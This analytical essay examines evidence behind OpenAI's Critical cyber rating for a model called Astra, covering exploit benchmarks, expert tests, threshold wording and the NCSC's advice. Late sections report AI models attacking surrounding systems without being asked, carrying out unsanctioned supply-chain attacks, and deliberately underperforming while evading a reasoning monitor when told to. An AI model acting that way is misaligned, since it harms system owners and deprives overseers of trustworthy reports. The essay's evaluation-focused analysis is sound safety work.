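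- *Complete attacks.* It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

"Hardened" means that someone has deliberately made a system difficult to break into, for example by switching on extra protections.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

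On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI had previously said only that it "cannot rule out" the rating. By then, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and delayed a large training run until 28 August. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the length of these delays doesn't show how seriously it took Astra's test scores.

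The release began on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the following days. The restrictions mainly limit what the model will do. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. At first, only a small group of testers could use the full cyber capabilities.

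### Matching the evidence to the threshold

OpenAI's most quoted result comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Marks for each flaw start when the model reaches the faulty code and rise to the full 16 when it runs code of its own. Each flaw's score combines five attempts, and the final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

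Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the test gives partial marks, Sol may have fully exploited fewer than 78.5% of the flaws. For example, a model that fully exploited 30 of the 41 flaws and earned a quarter of the marks on the other 11 would score about 80%.

The perfect score is weak evidence for the Critical rating, because ExploitBench supplies the flaw and the threshold requires a model to find one. OpenAI also suspects that Astra learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

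OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code in 39.0% of attempts and Sol in 5.5%. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to a limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% for runs that hit fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead from about seven times Sol's score to about three and a half times. Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because the newer test gives no partial marks and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully.

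The expert-led tests match the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 sub-agents, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised it for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts found that the build used in the test lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system.

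The table compares the condition about unknown flaws with the evidence for it.

| Words in the threshold | Closest evidence | What OpenAI still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system | Very little, although outsiders can't check the exploits while OpenAI withholds the product names |
| "of all severity levels" | Several severe flaws | That skill with severe flaws extends to the rest |
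| "many" | One browser and one operating system in the expert-led tests, plus other products in Irregular's tests | That success on a few products extends to many |
| "hardened" | The browser's official release and a hardened version of the operating system | That these are hardened enough to count |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used software | That browsers and operating systems can stand in for power grids and banks |
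| "without human intervention" | Experts only supervised | That asking for a second browser exploit doesn't count as intervention |

The word "many" requires the largest inference about numbers. Even if OpenAI had chosen its two targets at random from all hardened systems, which it didn't, succeeding on both would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. But "many" doesn't have to mean "most", and if Astra could break into 16% of the world's hardened systems, that would surely be many.

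OpenAI reports further successes in Sandbox Bench, an internal test in which Astra exploited 10 of 22 targets and Sol exploited one. All but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. These results are better evidence of exploiting "many" systems than of exploiting "hardened" ones, because the targets resemble an outer layer of OpenAI's own systems that the company doesn't rely on for security.

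Irregular's results are evidence against the rating, because Astra failed on "fully hardened" targets and on all the hardest challenges. But there were only seven of the hardest challenges, according to OpenAI's system card, so the exact 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on them runs from 0% to 41%. Irregular and OpenAI's experts may disagree mostly about what "hardened" means. Neither names its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular's were tougher.

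The biggest gap is between popular software and critical systems. Many critical organisations run ordinary browsers and operating systems, so an exploit for either could give an attacker a way in. But a power station also depends on specialised equipment whose source code an attacker may not have, whereas OpenAI's experts gave Astra the code. Astra's results on SRE-Bench narrow this gap a little. The tasks involved working out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code, and Astra fully solved 88.0% of them in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

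OpenAI's plain-language summaries make the gap harder to see. The *Safety overview* (2026) describes the threshold as exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", omitting the words "critical" and "of all severity levels". The launch announcement refers to hardened browsers and operating systems, but the system card describes only one of each.

That summary suggests that OpenAI relied on the condition about unknown flaws. In September, OpenAI had less evidence for the condition about complete attacks. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, while Sol solved six. AISI's later result on Zero Energy was better evidence, since Astra took over a simulated, hardened company network when given only a goal. This result independently supports OpenAI's rating, although the network was not a real target.

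### What a threat model adds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends the opposite order, from harm to test. A developer should first describe a severe attack, including who carries it out, against whom, by what steps and with what damage. It should then find the attack's bottlenecks, as Google did for its own test, and choose evaluations that cover them. Finally, it should state its assumptions and update them as attackers change their methods.

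This procedure would show which test results matter. Suppose a developer worries about criminals shutting down a hospital, and the hardest step is lateral movement from an office computer to the hospital's backups. The developer would then learn little about the threat from a perfect score on browser exploits, but a modest score on lateral movement might justify restrictions.

OpenAI's system card starts from three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The expert-led tests come closest to the self-spreading exploit, but the browser exploit needs someone to open a file and the operating system exploit needs an account on the machine, so neither would spread by itself. OpenAI describes no test against an industrial control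 system or a financial network. Its rating is good evidence that Astra has skills these attacks would use, but it doesn't show that Astra could carry one out.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds into four types, which differ in how directly they relate to harm:

- *Compute thresholds* depend on how much computing power the developer used in training. They are the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger.
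- *Capability thresholds* depend on what the model can do, as OpenAI's do.
- *Outcome thresholds* describe a specific harmful scenario and ask whether the model would make it possible.
- *Risk thresholds* set an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. They are the most direct, but they depend on uncertain estimates like SaferAI's.

Meta's outcome threshold is easier to check than OpenAI's wording. A model meets it if it can automatically take over a company-sized network that follows best practice, with all updates installed and more than a password required to log in. Testers could build such a network and run the model against it. They would still have to agree on what counts as best practice, and the Forum finds limited consensus on that.

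No single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum recommends judging all the evidence together. OpenAI followed this advice with Astra by combining evidence from benchmarks, its own experts and an outside company. But the Forum acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which combination is enough, so the decision still depends partly on the judgement of the company that wants to sell the model. The Forum has a similar interest, because its members are AI developers.

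### Why OpenAI rates models before it is sure

OpenAI acted on much weaker evidence when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The threshold for that rating was High, one level below Critical. High covers models that automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High a few months earlier, but expected models to cross the threshold soon.

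OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary" tests, each with a score that serves as a warning. One used professional-level CTFs, another used flaws in real web applications, and the third was a cyber range. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated the model as High because it could no longer rule that rating out.

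GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the CTFs but completed more of the 15 cyber range scenarios, 12 compared with GPT-5.2-Codex's 8. However, a scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would complete a scenario 56% of the time.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. It tested consistency with web application challenges, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three runs in 102, which could easily be luck. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, which is evidence against a higher rating.

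This would be poor evidence for a claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, but OpenAI didn't make that claim. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, came close when he called it the first model that "hits 'high'" on the framework, as quoted in Fortune (2026). The company's announcement said it lacked "definitive evidence". Someone who read only Altman's post would think OpenAI had shown that the model had High capability, when it had only failed to rule that out.

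Whether a precautionary rating makes sense depends on the cost of each mistake. If restrictions cost the same whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, they are worth imposing when:

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of restrictions / (loss without restrictions × share of loss they prevent)

In an invented example, a dangerous model would cause £400 million of losses, and restrictions costing £10 million would prevent half of them. The restrictions are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. With a threshold this low, a finding of "cannot rule out" is a sensible basis for action. If the restrictions cost £100 million, the threshold would rise to 50%, and OpenAI would need much stronger evidence to justify them.

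A rating that is too high mostly harms legitimate users. After the February rating, people who often used GPT-5.3-Codex for risky security work had to verify their identity, and OpenAI sent some requests to a weaker model. The burden on users grew with Astra, as OpenAI warned that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Delays in finding flaws also help attackers, because a team that loses access to models like those in the British government's hackathons may leave serious flaws unfixed.

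If a model's rating is too low, attackers get a capability before defenders have prepared for it. The developer's own tests can also be left badly guarded. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC warned that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. OpenAI can loosen unnecessary restrictions on a hosted model within days of learning that they aren't needed, but it can't undo a break-in. This is a strong reason to restrict first and investigate afterwards, provided that OpenAI does investigate and then loosens any restrictions that prove unnecessary.

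Precaution still requires an estimate of risk, because the formula includes a loss, but a rough range is often enough. If the losses could be from £200 million to £2 billion, the required chance in the first example is between 1% and 10%. A developer who thinks the true chance is about 30% can therefore act without narrowing the range of losses.

### Why the release needed stronger evidence

OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, and a lower bound is enough to justify a Critical rating. If Astra can already build these exploits, any capability the testers missed would only strengthen the case for that rating. OpenAI could assign it without predicting how many attacks would follow.

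Releasing the model was a different kind of decision because OpenAI had to believe that its safeguards would hold. Testers who miss an exploit give the model too low a capability score, but if they miss a way around the safeguards, the safeguards look stronger than they are. The release therefore needed an upper bound on what attackers could get from Astra, which is much harder to establish than a lower bound.

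Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into harmful cyber work, while Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and also uses filters and account monitoring. It could also be higher for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

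OpenAI's tests of unprompted misbehaviour had a similar weakness. OpenAI set up decoys to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in roughly half the tests, and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. Both tests ran without the production safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the difference. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

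Low capability scores may become less trustworthy too. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. This matters if OpenAI ever wants to show that a future model is below the Critical threshold. It doesn't weaken the Critical rating, since a model can't fake a working exploit. These tests gave no evidence that Astra hides its abilities without being told to.

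### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC published its advice on 1 December, alongside AISI's results. In it, Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that Zero Energy didn't prove AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

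These statements are consistent because an old assessment can be wrong even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a company wrote in 2025 that only a skilled human team could take over a well-protected network. One credible counterexample is enough to make that assumption unsafe, and Zero Energy is close to one. But the company can't use it to work out whether its yearly chance of a serious breach is now 2% or 20%.

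The NCSC's cut-off date doesn't come from the test. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so on this evidence the important change came with Astra in the late summer of 2026. An assessment from that spring could be just as outdated as one from 2025. The date is best read as a simple rule that catches the oldest assessments. A company would do better to check its assessments, whatever their date, for assumptions about what attackers can't do.

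Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This claim goes beyond the simulation result because it also draws on what the NCSC knows about the security of real networks. The inference is reasonable, especially since AI agents had already broken into several real organisations during tests. But "some share" could mean one network in a thousand or one in three. The claim is precise enough to support a warning, but an insurer would need to know the actual share to set prices.

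Most of the steps the NCSC recommends would be sensible even without the Zero Energy simulation. They include passkeys (a replacement for passwords), tested backups and fewer systems exposed to the internet, and Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new. The NCSC's annual review, published a month earlier, had found that most successful attacks still used known flaws, weak passwords and deception, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The case for these measures therefore rests on 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, as well as on one simulated network, which mainly adds urgency.

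Some of the steps are disruptive, so whether to take them depends on the size of the risk. The NCSC wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take internet-facing systems offline if they can't be scanned, patched or monitored. A hospital that installs an update without testing it may break equipment it needs, and one that disconnects an old booking system will have to cancel appointments. A hospital can't tell whether the disruption is worthwhile from a lower bound on what AI can do. It also has to know how exposed the system is and how likely anyone is to attack it.

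OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards lower the immediate risk, but Haigh expects open-weight models with similar cyber capabilities during 2027, because AISI has found that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones. This is the only forecast in the advice, and it assumes that a gap measured on earlier models will hold for much harder attacks. AISI can check it by running each new open-weight model on Zero Energy. Organisations will have more time for the expensive steps than the NCSC expects if the gap turns out to be two years, but some will take those steps too late if it is three months.
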